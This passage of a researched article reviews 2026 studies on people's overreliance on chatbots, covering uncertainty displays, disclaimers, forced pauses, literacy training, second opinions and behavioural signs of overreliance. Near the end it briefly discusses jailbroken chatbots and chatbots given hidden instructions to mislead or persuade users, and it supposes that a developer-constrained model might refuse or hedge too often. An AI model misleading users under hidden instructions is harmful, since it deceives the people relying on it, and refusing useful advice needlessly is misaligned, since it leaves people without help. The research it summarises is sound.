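None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the chatbot more often, and no display reliably widened the gap in agreement between right and wrong answers. One likely reason is that models often assign high confidence to their mistakes, and a wrong answer with little red on it looks safe. The display of reasoning steps discouraged checking, with people clicking on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty display. They may have treated the display as a check already done for them.

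A chatbot can also express doubt in words, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that the effect depends heavily on the phrasing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without making them more accurate. Hedging doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if the model hedges just as much on both.

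### Tone and disclaimers in medical advice

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about health problems such as chest pain, a rash or a child's fever. The chatbot's advice was accurate or inaccurate, confident or tentative, and came with or without a disclaimer. Participants said whether they thought the advice was accurate, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

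The tone made little difference. People tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when the researchers had classed its wording as tentative. They were more willing to follow the two tentative wrong answers (about 3.7 on a seven-point scale) than the three confident ones (2.4 to 2.9). One of the tentative answers put a headache with disturbed vision down to "probably just eye strain". The answers concerned different illnesses, so the tone may not explain the difference.

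Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. Depending on the exchange, 50% to 89% of participants would do so after advice with a disclaimer, and 41% to 89% after advice without one. The 89% with a disclaimer came from an exchange in which the chatbot told someone to ignore heartburn, claiming it is never dangerous. More than three quarters of participants thought that advice was inaccurate, so the advice itself probably worried them more than the disclaimer did.

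The survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the researchers never showed the same advice with and without one. They also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician. The survey is weak evidence that disclaimers fail, but it gives no reason to rely on them.

### Pauses and training

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Designers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to checklists in medicine and aviation. In earlier research it reviews, people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. The designs that reduced overreliance the most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. This is a commercial problem, because an annoyed user can switch to another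 chatbot in seconds. A hospital, however, could require its staff to complete such a step, as it requires a second signature for some drugs.

*Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a study in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could impair it when they had plenty. A fixed delay therefore doesn't suit every situation, and the paper proposes unlocking the chatbot once the user has engaged with the problem. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for coloured marks that slow readers down. People kept skimming when the marks added too little friction and found them a burden when they added too much.

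Training requires effort from users once rather than with every answer. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on AI were less willing than others to accept vaguely worded prompts for a science task (52% against 79%). When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other students. They were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct, though mainly when the prompt had been precise. This last result is the most useful because the others could reflect general suspicion alone.

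Teaching people about AI may have little effect on how much they trust it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a model in training. Those who took it scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much shorter lesson. They had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a warning that such models make honest mistakes, can have hidden motives and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. A version that also revealed which side the chatbot would argue worked no better. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which suggests that people became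 wary of being persuaded rather than of chatbots in general.

Orchinik and Rand tested the warning on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They didn't test whether it also makes people resist a chatbot that is telling them something true and useful. The warning would do harm if, for example, it led a patient to ignore sound advice to see a doctor.

### Second opinions and evidence

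People who doubt one chatbot can ask another. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this with 348 people in Japan, who predicted strangers' incomes, criminal reoffending or interest in a second date. Each AI adviser was right 70% of the time. People with three advisers were a few percentage points more accurate than people with one on the income and dating tasks, but not on reoffending. People with five advisers did no better than people with three.

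With three advisers, a lot depended on whether they agreed. The table covers cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Right majority followed: unanimous | Right majority followed: split | Wrong majority followed: unanimous | Wrong majority followed: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| **Reoffending** | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
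| **Dating** | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A dissenting adviser kept many people from following the majority when it was wrong, but also kept many from following it when it was right. The researchers didn't assign the splits at random, and the advisers may have disagreed mostly on harder cases, so the dissent may not explain the whole difference.

Wrong advice is more likely to mislead users when AIs agree on it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AIs. When teams started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A second opinion can also entrench a user's own mistake. Teams that needed correct advice failed to take it up in only 3.9% of cases overall, but in 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. Chatbots trained on similar text may share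 errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had even weaker evidence, because they checked the chatbot's answer with the same chatbot.

People did better when they were shown evidence and left to reach their own verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people judge whether statements were true with help from an AI fact-checker. On cases where the model was fairly unsure, people who saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict were right 79.3% of the time when that verdict was correct, versus 61.5% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Other versions, which showed more of the model's own judgment, made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

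Few other remedies pass the two-number test so clearly, though the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment do. The obstacle is that people have to read the evidence. These participants were asked to check facts, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants usually did not open the links.

### Signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard use

Most of these remedies interrupt everyone, including people who would have checked the chatbot's answers anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a program could use to choose whom to interrupt. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted false information, such as wrong admission prices,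 in the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it affected people's work.

They linked five patterns of behaviour to overreliance:

- **Copying:** in the trip task, heavy overreliers pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- **Reading first:** people who relied less on the chatbot often read the task carefully before they turned to it.
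- **Switching:** heavy overreliers went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, while others read its answer once and then worked alone.
- **Rough editing:** they scrolled quickly to the start or end of a page and moved large blocks of text, where others corrected particular words.
- **Hesitating:** nine people paused, questioned the chatbot about a doubtful answer and ended up accepting it.

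Liu and colleagues suggest prompts that fit what a user is doing. For example, a program could mark the names and numbers in a pasted paragraph, or point a hesitating user to another source. The researchers haven't tested these prompts, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

The link between copying and overreliance is also partly built into the measure, because someone who pastes whole paragraphs containing planted errors will score high almost by definition. In ordinary use most of those paragraphs would be correct, and copying them quickly would often be a sensible way to save time. A program may be able to detect a hasty reader from mouse movements, but it can't tell from them whether the answer is wrong. Prompts would therefore work best if the program combined them with some independent sign that the answer was doubtful.

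### Who should carry the burden

Developers can instead change the model so that users have less to catch, by reducing errors, adding sources or training it to withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice on personal finance. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received, apparently because they found it less tiring to evaluate. Other people tended to accept less. All the advice was sound and the AI withheld it at random, so the experiment measured only acceptance of correct advice. A model that withheld answers mainly when they were wrong would prevent overreliance even if users were no more careful.

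Denecke and Gabarron argue that safety cannot depend on users' vigilance. The time that checking would take is one reason to agree. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week each took two minutes to check one answer, they would spend 10 million hours a week on it. A developer can fix a common error once for everybody, and has far more evidence of where its model fails than a user who sees one fluent answer at a time.

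The argument for leaving some of the checking to users is that they have information the developer lacks. A nurse, for example, knows the child's weight and can read the label on the bottle. Better models will still make mistakes, and by Dell'Acqua's reasoning people may check less as those mistakes become rarer. A developer held responsible for every error might also refuse or hedge so often that people would lose useful advice.

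How much that loss matters depends on what people would do instead. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* points out that a health worker who rejects a right answer can fall back on training, supervisors and colleagues. That is a good reason to make a hospital's chatbot cautious, but it applies less when someone at home uses a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor.

The developer should therefore carry most of the burden, since it knows more about the errors and can act with less effort. It can also make the remaining checks easier by showing evidence next to the claims that matter. Employers can require a check where a mistake could kill, as the nurse's ward does. But some of the burden is shifting to users instead. Denecke and Gabarron cite research showing that many commercial chatbots have dropped their medical disclaimers. Generic disclaimers may do little good,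 but companies that remove them and still tell users in their terms to verify everything leave users responsible for checking without reminding them to do it.

### When someone has jailbroken the chatbot

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for their own use can tell it to leave out the warnings, and will probably ignore any that remain, having just argued their way past a refusal. Marks are harder to remove if separate software adds them after the model has written its answer, unless the person runs an open model on their own computer. Such marks might help someone asking about a risky combination of drugs. Refusing or blocking the request makes more sense when the user is an attacker, because helping them judge the answer could help them cause harm.

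Users have the opposite problem when somebody else has set up their chatbot to mislead them. They would welcome a warning, but whoever controls the chatbot has no reason to show one, and would not add the truth instruction or the corrections that worked in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

Remedies outside the conversation are more promising because the person running the chatbot can't switch them off. Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before they started chatting, and a school, an app store or a browser could show something similar. The general warning worked as well as the specific one, which helps because outsiders rarely know a chatbot's hidden aim. The researchers note that the effect may differ for factual beliefs. Users also keep their training whichever chatbot they use, and a model from another company wouldn't have the first one's hidden instructions.

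Users still need a reason to consult another source. In Liu and colleagues' study, the participants who hesitated took their doubts back to the chatbot that had misled them, as Bowen Wan did with her worries about her epilepsy medicine. Liu and colleagues collected their data with a browser extension, which works without the cooperation of the chatbot's developer. A similar program could detect when someone keeps returning to the same doubt and suggest that they ask a pharmacist.
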